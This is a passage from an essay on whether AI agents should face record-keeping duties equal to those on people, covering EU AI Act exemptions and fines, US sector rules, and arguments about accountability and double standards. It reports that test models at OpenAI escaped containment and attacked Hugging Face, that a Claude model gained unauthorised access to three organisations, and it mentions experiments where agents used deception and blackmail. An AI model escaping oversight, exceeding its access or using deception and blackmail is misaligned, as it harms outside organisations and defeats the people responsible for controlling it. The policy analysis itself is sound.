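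The exemption for private life frees individuals from deployers' obligations when they use an AI system in a "purely personal non-professional activity", but it does not free the provider. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop to sort family photographs or book a holiday need not keep its logs, even if the agent damages a stranger's website.

An accountant who uses the same agent for clients is working professionally, so the personal-use exemption does not apply. The Act still does not require the accountant to keep logs, because ordinary bookkeeping is not a high-risk use. For most agents on private laptops, the high-risk threshold therefore matters more than the personal-use exemption.

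The EU AI Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its prohibitions or come under its transparency rules. A volunteer who publishes a general-purpose open-source agent does not have to keep logs, but one who offers an open-source agent for scoring borrowers will be subject to the logging duties once they take effect.

Two exemptions matter to laboratories. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The second covers any research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or is put into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

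These exemptions may protect a secretive company better than a university group that publishes its work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who release their software alongside a paper, on platforms such as GitHub, may be subject to the Act. A company that keeps a far more capable agent inside its laboratory can still call its work pre-market testing.

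A developer can lose the exemption even if it keeps its agent in-house. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, so a developer that used its own agent to select staff there would have put it into service, and the agent would be high-risk. An agent that writes code or runs experiments, as a laboratory's agent is likely to do, generally would not be high-risk.

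### The dispute over agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), about 700 agents carried out the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both incidents began in tests, so European regulators had to consider whether the Act applied.

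The Commission, which enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models, has given more than one answer. It told MLex (2026) in September that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

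In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter on a third possibility, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, so on this reading the fault lies in what the companies did before the agents escaped.

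The Act's text gives the companies a good argument. It defines placing on the market as making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. An agent that breaks out of a test has reached outsiders, but nobody has supplied it to them. The exception for real-world testing also fits awkwardly, because it concerns tests that a developer chooses to run outside the laboratory, and these developers were trying to keep the agents in.

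The opposing argument is based more on the exemption's purpose. Legislators exempted testing because a contained experiment should not hurt outsiders, and that reason no longer applies when an agent being tested attacks another company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that nobody could read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" for agents that escape.

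Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to state its interpretation soon and does not think case-by-case assessment gives enough legal certainty. He argues that the Act needs updating if the exemption covers escaped agents. Updating the Act seems safer than stretching the definition of a market.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin that month or in January.

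Even if the Commission won, Article 12 would not apply to laboratory agents. The article covers high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model under test is not one merely because it is powerful. The AI Office can demand information about an escape, but this helps only if the developer recorded the relevant events. The main European dispute about exempting agents is therefore about risk assessment, and neither outcome would close the gap in the logging duties.

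### The size of the fines

Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for poor logging is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some papers on AI agents wrongly give the figure as 7%, which is the rate for practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text that sets out both tiers.

Failing to keep logs falls under the lower tier of fines. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16, which requires providers to keep logs. Article 99(4), on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a maximum fine of 3% of turnover for breaches of Article 16 and of the deployer's obligations in Article 26. Mistakenly applying the 7% maximum to a company with a turnover of €10 billion would raise its maximum fine from €300 million to €700 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower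 of the percentage and the Act's fixed sum. No company can be fined for these breaches until the postponed duties begin.

A separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 101*, covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine them up to the same 3% or €15 million for intentional or negligent breaches, including failure to supply documents it has requested. Part of the provision works as a duty to hand over records, though it does not prescribe which records a developer must create.

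### Older rules that already reach agents

Some of the firmest duties on AI agents' records come from laws that do not mention agents. SEC Rule 17a-4 makes no exception for messages written by software. If a brokerage's AI agent tells a customer that an order has gone through, the firm must keep the message as it would if an employee had sent it.

The rule also covers internal communications. If these include messages between two of a firm's own agents, the firm may have to keep every exchange that goes into a recommendation. Two employees who discussed the same recommendation in person would normally leave no record, so the same rule could produce a much fuller record of the agents' discussions than of the employees'.

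Credit law applies to lending decisions that AI agents help make. In Circular 2023-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, told lenders that they must give accurate and specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use AI. They cannot just tick the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if it is not the real one. The circular is only guidance, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so lenders would still have to give reasons if the Bureau withdrew the circular.

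Regulation B's retention rule can also cover an AI agent's notes. If an agent writes that a freelancer's income looks unstable and the lender relies on that note, it should stay in the application file. But the rule does not clearly require the lender to create a note if the agent reaches the same conclusion without writing it down. It may then be hard to check whether the lender's stated reason for its decision is accurate.

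California goes further for employment. Regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum. The regulations cover software that makes or assists in employment decisions, including agents that rank job applicants. The data include the system's inputs and outputs, so a rejected applicant has a better chance of learning why, if the employer's system recorded enough.

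HIPAA, an older law, can cover an agent that the EU AI Act misses. It requires US hospitals to log activity in their patient-data systems, whether a nurse or a program opens a file, so it already covers what the agent with administrator rights does there. But the log may show only that the agent's account deleted a record, not who instructed the agent or what permissions it had.

Sector rules exempt few AI agents outright, but they keep the limits of the older record-keeping duties. They work best when an agent produces something the law already recognises, such as a customer message or a credit file. They cover the agent's intermediate steps less well, and they do not apply when an agent causes harm outside a regulated sector. A court can order a company to hand over records during a lawsuit, but it cannot recover steps that nobody recorded.

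### Guidance and bills

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has also relied on existing law. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, it said that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they develop or use them. British data protection law already requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, which gives them a reason to keep records of what an agent does with personal data. But the law does not prescribe a standard log for agents, and it matters little when an agent handles no personal data.

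Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable for the agent and monitor it once it is running. The framework is voluntary, so it imposes no record-keeping duty.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act) on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. His office's summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), defines an agent as a system that can perceive its environment, act and make decisions with minimal human oversight in pursuit of a goal. The summary presents the bill as a way to protect competition and give customers a choice of agents. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley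 and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, is a separate proposal.

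## The argument that equal power should carry equal records

A gap in the law is a fault only if the missing duty ought to exist. People who favour parity believe that it should, and their argument has four premises:

1. Whoever holds consequential power over other people owes them a means of checking its use.
2. That check requires records.
3. AI agents exercise comparable power.
4. Nothing about agents defeats the duty.

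They conclude that agents should not be exempt from record-keeping duties.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, so a critic has to reject at least one. Someone who regards agents as tools can still accept a modest form of premise 3, since an agent exercises power whether that power belongs to it or to its principal. Under premise 4, the considerations that might defeat the duty include privacy, candour, cost and doubts about whether agents' records are reliable. Later sections discuss these. This section tests premises 1 and 2, because the duty depends on them.

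### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a person or body the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them every time. But if no consequence is possible, Bovens regards the actor as merely supplying information.

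In the credit example, the lender is the actor and the forum might be a regulator or a court. If the lender's agent produces a perfect log but no outsider can question the lender about it, the lender is not accountable in this sense. Publishing the log would not be enough either, because nobody in particular would have the job of judging it.

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping, and at first subjects accounted to their rulers. Bovens recalls that in 1085 William I made England's property holders declare what they owned, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Today citizens expect officials to account to them. Records can therefore strengthen a powerful actor as easily as restrain one. They restrain it only if the people under its power, or someone acting for them, can use the records.

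Bovens finds three main reasons for accountability in the literature on public bodies. It lets voters control the officials to whom they have delegated authority, discourages abuse of power, and makes organisations learn from their failures. The first reason does not apply to a private lender, which has no voters, but the other two do. A lender can treat applicants unfairly, and if it has to explain its refusals, it may discover that its agent has been misreading payslips.

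### What a harmed person can prove

The need for redress also supports premise 1, because someone else usually holds the evidence that a harmed person needs. TinyFish, a vendor of AI agents, describes a minor case in Australia in which one person's agent cancelled another person's booking for a gym class. The only public evidence was screenshots taken by the person who deployed the agent, and the person who lost the booking had no evidence at all. Australian privacy law gives people access to the personal information that an organisation holds about them, but it did not oblige the gym or its booking platform to keep a record of cancellations. TinyFish argues that whoever operates a system should pay for the record, since nobody else can make one when the system acts.

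*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) examines American benefits systems, where the stakes were much higher. Due process is the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure, which normally includes notice of the reasons and a chance to contest them. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorized.

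Neither Colorado's system nor a similar one in Texas kept an audit trail, although the designers could have included one. Caseworkers could not look up which facts and rules had produced a decision, so they could not check an individual's case for errors.

Citron gives the example of a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. She is homeless under federal law, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misjudged her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have written a rule that wrongly excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. The decision may also have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question that caseworkers had to answer in the system although no federal or state policy called for it.

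Her rights depend on which explanation is correct. If the facts were wrong, she is entitled to contest them at a hearing. If the programmers in effect made a new rule, the agency should have published it and invited comments first. Without an audit trail, she cannot tell which of her rights the agency violated, let alone prove it. An applicant refused by a lender's agent is in a similar position. Misreading a payslip is a different wrong from applying an unlawful criterion, but the applicant sees the same refusal either way.

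Records of other people's cases can matter too. A company sued for negligence may argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do. The best reply would be evidence that the agent had done something similar before, which the company is likely to hold.

The Constitution's due process clauses bind governments, so Citron's argument does not automatically cover a bank. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extend it to automated systems that score people. They argue that regulators should be able to test these systems and that people should have a meaningful opportunity to challenge decisions based on a wrong score. For private companies, this is a proposal about what the law should be and needs its own defence.

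### Columnists and donors

A newspaper columnist can end a politician's career, and a rich donor can decide which of a university's departments grow. Neither has to record how they reached their decisions. Critics of premise 1 infer that power alone does not create a duty to keep records. They think the duty comes with an office, a licence or a dangerous activity. Brokers accept it when they register, and airlines have it because their failures can kill people.

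The columnist is the easier case to answer. A column is public, so its target can see what the columnist did and reply to it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) explain in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law also has a reason to be lenient with people who speak in public. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because a rule that was harder on speakers would frighten people out of saying valuable things. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not extend to AI programs, which have no political liberty and do not censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit. The person using the program may well be afraid, but that concerns the user's privacy and freedom rather than the agent's.

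Donors are harder to fit into premise 1. A donor spends their own money, and the university can refuse it, but a large enough gift still changes the prospects of people who had no say in it. When lawmakers have wanted records of such influence, they have often required the recipient to keep them. American political campaigns, for example, must record the names of all but their smallest donors, but the donors don't have to keep any records. This supports the critics, because the duty falls on the institution rather than on whoever has the power.

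Premise 1 is therefore too broad. A more defensible version would apply only to those who hold consequential power through an office, a licence or an activity that puts others at serious risk. Bovens's account fits this version better, since he writes about public authority and regards reporting to society at large as basically voluntary. The narrower premise excludes an agent that books holidays but still covers one that decides benefit claims or credit applications. It also covers an agent with administrator rights at a hospital, because that agent could endanger patients.

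The argument for parity still holds after this change, because an agent that wrote a newspaper column would have to keep only the records required of a columnist, which are almost none. The columnist and the donor are counterexamples to a general theory of power, but neither is a case of the law treating a person and an agent differently for doing the same thing.

### The delegation argument

Suppose a bank must keep a record when its staff make a certain decision, but the law exempts decisions made by AI agents. If the bank replaces the staff with an agent, it can make the same decisions about the same customers without keeping any record. A company should not be able to escape a legal duty by changing who or what does the work.

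This delegation argument rests on far fewer assumptions than the general one. It starts from the bank's existing duty, so it doesn't have to explain why power creates duties or which powerful people owe them. It assumes only that the reason for the duty still applies when an agent does the work. The agent need not have any power. Someone who regards agents as tools should find the argument especially easy to accept, because on that view the bank makes the decision whether or not it uses an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to give agents duties about as broad as those of people, whereas the delegation argument leaves the duty with the bank.

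Ayres and Balkin defend the same principle for liability, arguing that people should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. A company that uses AI for fiduciary work, in which it must put the client's interests first, must meet the same high standard as a human fiduciary. These rules govern conduct rather than records, but the incentive is similar. If automation removed a duty, companies would gain most by automating the work where that duty was most burdensome.

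The law already holds brokers responsible for their records when an outside vendor stores them, as TinyFish points out. It would be odd if they could shed that duty by installing software when they cannot do so by hiring another company.

A company or agency can also lose records through automation even when the law grants no exemption. When an applicant failed, the Colorado system displayed only "Eligibility Denied" and didn't identify the failed test. The agencies still had a constitutional duty to give people proper notice of the reasons, but the systems they had bought made that very hard. Citron warns that contractors are inclined to leave out audit trails to save money, and therefore recommends making the trails mandatory.

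*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of practitioners' concerns about AI agents, notes that regulators want an agent's deployer to be responsible for it. But practitioners report that deployers can find it hard to keep a person overseeing every agent and its decisions. If there is no record either, a deployer such as a bank may not know what its agent did.

The argument is limited because the reason for a record-keeping rule does not always apply to an agent. Airlines record their pilots' working hours because tired pilots make mistakes, but an agent doing the same work would not get tired, so the record would be unnecessary. Each rule therefore needs checking against its purpose before it is applied to an agent.

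The argument also doesn't support requiring records from AI agents where people owe none. If a receptionist had cancelled the booking in the Australian case, the gym would have had no duty to record that either. The person who lost the place would need a new rule requiring a record, and the case for that rule would have to rest on premise 1.

Even for a bank, the delegation argument justifies requiring only the records that staff would have had to keep. A loan officer does not have to record the order in which they opened an applicant's documents, so the argument gives no reason to require that in an agent's log. Whether agents should keep fuller records than people is a separate question.

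Some of the most serious cases have no human counterpart. The hundreds of agents that left a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face were not doing a job that staff had previously done under a record-keeping duty. An argument for requiring records in such cases has to start from the danger to outsiders, as the argument for flight recorders did.

Finally, the delegation argument requires equal treatment but doesn't establish how much anyone should record. A legislature could satisfy it by abolishing the duty for staff as well. This is a real possibility in brokerage, where the SEC is already considering looser rules.

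### Whether being recorded changes conduct

Records might check power by deterring misuse or by letting an investigator reconstruct what happened. Washington, DC, hoped for both when it gave its police officers body cameras. The Lab @ DC's *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program* explains that the cameras might encourage better behaviour and that the footage might be useful as evidence.

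There were good reasons to expect that being recorded would deter misconduct. In earlier studies, people who believed that someone was watching them gave more to charity, followed recycling rules more closely and stole less. Police officers are a useful test for record-keeping because they plainly hold consequential power. According to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, the most commonly cited study before the Washington trial was a 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, which suggested that body cameras had a calming effect.

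In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned 1,189 officers in Washington to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them. They published their analysis plan before obtaining the results and followed each district's officers for about seven months. The officers largely kept to their assigned groups. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

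The cameras had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The main analysis covered 1,922 officers in the seven ordinary police districts. The estimated effect was 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year (standard error 87), so the data are compatible with anything from about 97 fewer to 245 more. For civilian complaints, the estimate was 57 more (standard error 41), which makes a large fall unlikely.

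Yokum and colleagues considered several ways they might have missed a real effect. Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras might have restrained both groups. But use of force and complaints against officers didn't change in either group when the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones and street cameras might also have already had whatever effect recording can have, so the researchers looked at use of force at night, when fewer of those cameras would be filming, and again found no effect.

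Other randomised trials have had mixed results. Yokum and colleagues summarise a series in Britain and the United States in which force seemed to rise at some sites and fall at others. Complaints fell in some experiments but not in others. Many earlier trials were small or assigned cameras by shift. With shift assignment, the same officer might work with a camera one day and without it the next. An officer used to the camera might behave the same way on both days, which would make the camera's effect harder to detect. The Washington trial avoided that problem and was the largest of its kind at the time, so it deserves more weight than any one of the others, though it covers a single city.

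The trial tested adding one more record to a job that already produced many. Washington's officers had to report their own uses of force, and the researchers relied on those reports. If cameras reduced force but also made officers report more of it, the reports could have hidden the reduction, though Yokum and colleagues think it implausible that they hid a large one. The trial also varied which officers wore cameras but not how often supervisors watched the footage, so officers might still respond to a greater chance of review.

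Even with those reservations, the results are a reason not to defend record-keeping mainly as a deterrent. For AI agents, records would have to deter the people who build and deploy them, who are further from the act than a police officer holding a baton.

### Reconstructing what happened

A record can be worth keeping even if it changes nobody's behaviour. A flight recorder helps investigators find the cause of a crash even if no pilot flies differently because of it. The Washington trial provides little evidence about this use of records. The researchers found no effect on whether prosecutors pursued the officers' arrests or on how the cases ended, but they had data only on the initial charges and called the analysis preliminary. They did not measure whether the footage helped anyone establish the truth about a disputed encounter.

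Outsiders can sometimes check a system without records of its past decisions, which is another difficulty for Premise 2. In 2007 reviewers ran six test cases for food stamps through the Texas system, and it got four wrong. Citron recommends regular testing of this kind, with independent experts devising the cases. Such testing can expose a faulty rule before it has harmed anyone, which no record of past decisions can do.

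Testing shows how a system tends to behave, but a person contesting a refusal needs to know what it did in their case. Running the case again may not show this, because an AI agent may treat the same file differently the second time, or the provider may have replaced the model since. Testing is therefore a weaker substitute for records for agents than it was for the benefits systems, which applied fixed rules.

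How much an investigator needs to reconstruct depends on the legal standard. Ayres and Balkin want courts to judge the use of AI by objective standards, such as whether those who designed and deployed a program took reasonable care, because they think AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. Under such a standard, a claimant would need to know what the agent did and how its developer and deployer had trained and supervised it, but would have less need of its reasoning trace. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm even if it took care, the claimant would need less still, though someone would have to show that the agent caused the harm. Premise 2 therefore gives stronger support to a duty to record an agent's actions than to a duty to keep everything it writes before acting.

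A complete record can also be false. Colorado's caseworkers had to enter fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. An audit trail would have shown the data the system acted on, but an investigator would still have had to find out which entries caseworkers had made up.

Even a true record does nothing by itself. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish answerability, which a record can provide, from accountability, which requires that an explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy or a penalty. They propose that organisations record a consequential decision before acting on it, including who made it, who challenged it and whether anyone could still stop it. The proposal covers the standing instructions that agents carry out, and they would ask the same questions of a hospital or factory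 that uses AI as of the company that builds it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that reviewers should judge the decision rather than its outcome, because decision-makers judged by outcomes would protect themselves by avoiding difficult cases, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. After an accident, a deployer could then use the record in its own defence if it had tested the agent and answered the warnings in writing, but not if it had ignored a warning without giving a reason.

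## Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people

Under the delegation argument, a bank should keep the same records whether its staff or an agent does the work. Some regulators want more from machines, because software seems harder to understand than a loan officer. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that nobody can see inside a loan officer's head either. They think regulators who demand an account of a machine's inner workings apply a double standard.

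Their paper is about explanations, not records, but a company could make the same complaint about a rule that required fuller logs from its AI agents than from its staff.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They object to the kind of explanation that some policymakers have in mind. In 2018, for example, a committee of the UK House of Lords wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues worry that such rules would keep better tools out of the fields that need them most. Their argument has four premises:

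1. People cannot reveal the mental processes behind their decisions. They can only give reasons, which may be mistaken.
2. Such reasons are good enough even for serious decisions, such as prison sentences.
3. Software can supply explanations of a similar kind.
4. The standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides.

They conclude that regulators should accept from software the kind of explanation they accept from people.

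The third premise draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations that cite beliefs and desires from those that cite a thing's design or physics. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, people accept that explanation without asking about her neurons. Similarly, an insurer's software could show a driver that they would have got the lowest price if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night. The driver could dispute that explanation without knowing how the model works.

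Zerilli and colleagues support their first premise with psychology and studies of courts. One review found that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, despite judges' efforts to be impartial. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to justify it, so the written reasons can hide the real ones. Appeals only partly remedy this, because higher courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

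*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple experiment in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The researchers asked about this in every way they could think of, but the participants kept denying that the other people had influenced them.

Zerilli and colleagues also cite a study in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, 60% of people agreed when the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93% agreed when the person gave only the empty reason that they had to make copies. The empty reason stopped working when the person wanted to copy 20 pages instead of five, so people may pay more attention when more is at stake.

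Not everyone accepts that such studies discredit the reasons people ordinarily give for their actions. Sandis, in a paper on verbal reports, argues that people often know which considerations they acted on, even if they don't know why those considerations seemed like reasons to them. A commentary on Newell and Shanks (2014), *Unconscious influences on decision making*, warns against judging everyday moral decisions by how people rationalise hard or marginal cases.

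A loan officer may know that they refused an applicant over irregular income, but not why it bothered them more in that applicant than in another. Knowing the ground for refusal is enough to write the refusal letter, but an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know why the officer treated the two differently.

### The illusion of understanding people

People's decisions cause less concern than a machine's, which is odd if people are so opaque. *The Human Black-Box*, by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, suggests that this is because we overestimate how well we understand other people. In three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online, respondents rated how well they understood the way either a professional or an algorithm made the same decision, on a scale from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). Half of them had to explain the process in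 detail first. The table shows the average ratings.

| Decision | Who or what decides | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant is likely to reoffend | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant's video interview is | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows disease | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
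| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process lowered confidence in both cases, but much more for the professionals than for the algorithm. Judges and radiologists lost most of their lead over the algorithm, while recruiters kept a lead of 0.8 points.

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a professional does the same. To test this, they told some respondents that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending and told others that it is very difficult. After the attempt to explain, ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points among those told it was easy and by 0.48 among those told it was difficult. The manipulation made no significant difference to ratings for the algorithm.

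These results help explain why the public might hold machines to a stricter standard, but they don't show that the standard is wrong. There may be good reasons for it even if the demand for it began with an illusion. The experiments measured how confident people felt, not how much they could have found out about a particular judge or algorithm.

### People can bind themselves to their reasons

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that the reasons people give for a decision also shape their later decisions. Someone who gives a reason in public commits to acting on it, and others will criticise them if they don't. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire the next applicant with even less. So although the stated reason may have been wrong about the first decision, it becomes a better guide to later ones.

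Peters finds support in experiments that others use to show how little people know about themselves. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. But in follow-up studies, participants went on choosing the face they had defended. In another experiment, people who had unknowingly endorsed the opposite of their own political view often still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

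Cushman (2022), in *Rationalization is rational*, also observes that people often make up beliefs and desires to explain what they did, then adjust their actual ones to fit. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' view that the reasons people give may not explain a past decision, and Peters's view that those reasons can still shape the next one.

The explanation software that Peters has in mind, by contrast, is a separate program that studies a model's results and infers what drove them, without influencing the model. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, and ethnicity is correlated with age in the data. The program might report that age was the reason, and it would keep making that mistake until a programmer noticed.

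This difference is real, but it is little help to an applicant whom the recruiter has already rejected. It also applies less to AI agents than to the systems Peters discusses, because many agents can reread what they wrote earlier. How far those written reasons guide an agent's actions depends on how reliable its reasoning traces are. In either case, nobody can compare the stated reasons with later decisions unless someone keeps a record of them.

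### When reasons are not enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two situations that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One is a fault in a system's design. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people. Its automatic stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, which malfunctioned and reported the wrong angle, so the system pushed the nose down.

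In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That is a good explanation of the same kind as Mary's, but it leaves out what an engineer most needs to know, which is that one broken sensor could crash the aircraft.

Design can sometimes explain what people do, too. In Günther and Kasirzadeh's example, a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, and the disorder explains the swearing better than any supposed intention. But nobody understands the brain well enough to explain most human decisions this way, whereas engineers can often examine an algorithm's design, and they can also change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do.

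Zerilli and colleagues could answer that a passenger's family and an accident investigator need different information. Their argument is mainly about what to tell the people a decision affects, and engineers have always examined the design of machines that fail. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that explanations in terms of reasons will often be enough, but also considers when deeper ones are required. The dispute may therefore be narrower than it appears from the two papers.

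The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call "proper black boxes". An image-recognition system might identify dogs by combining the colours of several pixels in a formula that doesn't correspond to a tail or anything else a person would recognise. Nobody can say what such a system "believed" about the picture. A second program could produce a readable approximation, but nobody could check whether it matched what the system had computed. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the only explanation left is one of the system's design.

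That conclusion seems less helpful to the person affected. If the formula means nothing to anyone, a description of the network that computed it may not mean much either. The point also applies only partly to AI agents. The model inside an agent may be just as opaque, but the agent's actions, such as opening a document, sending a message or making a payment, are often easy to describe.

### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

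Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that software is as transparent as people, but objects that the hidden processes of the two are not equally safe. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar conditions, so their failings are much the same everywhere and we have long experience of them. AI systems change quickly, learn from different data and pursue different goals.

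Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that fulfils its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, something no human official would choose to do. In his more ordinary example, a prejudiced recruiter discriminates in ways that lawyers have learned to look for, but software might find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

The paper mostly describes what people fear and offers little evidence of how often it happens. The agents that left a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face give the argument some support, since an examiner testing people does not normally have to plan for candidates breaking into another company.

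Hill denies that he is defending a double standard. He would demand just as much transparency from people if new kinds of human minds appeared as quickly and unpredictably as new AI systems do. Zerilli and colleagues could accept that, since they want the standard to depend on the stakes. The remaining dispute is about how predictable agents are compared with staff, and regulators would need records of what agents have done to settle it. By Hill's reasoning, regulators could also relax the rules for a kind of agent that proved stable over many years.

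Zerilli and colleagues use the same principle to answer the worry that one algorithm can decide millions of cases. A supreme court's ruling can also bind an entire country, and they would hold both the algorithm and the court to a high standard.

Zerilli and colleagues are less convincing about punishment. Critics point out that algorithms, unlike people, don't fear dismissal or prison. They reply that machines need no incentive to behave well, because nothing can tempt them to behave badly. That was a reasonable claim about software that scores insurance applications, but it is harder to believe of agents that pursue goals, given the experiments in which agents used deception and blackmail.

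### Explaining a decision and recording an action

An explanation of a refused loan gives the agent's reasons. A log can show that the agent opened a payslip, entered a monthly income of $1,900 and issued the refusal. If the payslip lists $2,900, the applicant can prove the error without knowing how the model works.

The double-standard argument is much weaker against logging than against demands for explainable AI. It relies on the claim that people cannot reveal their mental processes, and a log of actions does not reveal them either. People already leave such records. A broker must record when an order arrived, and a hospital's system logs the files a nurse opens. Logging also mostly avoids the worry about losing accuracy, because a lender can log an agent's actions without switching to a simpler model.

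Zerilli and colleagues want close monitoring when the stakes are high. For parole decisions, medical screening and social work, they recommend that people and machines alike face both certification and regular performance checks, such as independent reviews and published reasons. Reviewers could hardly do this work without records of past decisions.

Making an AI agent as easy to check as a loan officer can require a fuller written record, because the officer can also testify. That could justify having the agent log each document it opens, even though parity alone doesn't require this and a lender might complain of a double standard.

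In a footnote, Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest that people's right to privacy might justify a double standard, since it protects them from intrusive forms of transparency and machines have no such right. They don't develop the idea, but it applies well to logging. An employer that recorded every click would be putting its staff under surveillance, whereas the same log of an agent does not wrong the agent, although it may reveal private information about the people the agent works for.

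### How machines can be easier to check

Zerilli and colleagues concede that if algorithms could be more transparent than people, that would be an important reason to hold them to a stricter standard. They wrote in 2018 that, to their knowledge, nobody had made this argument. Kleinberg and colleagues make it about discrimination in hiring, lending and similar decisions.

To build hiring software, a company collects data on past employees, chooses an outcome to predict and decides which facts about applicants the software may consider. One algorithm, called the trainer, uses these to produce another, called the screener, which scores new applicants.

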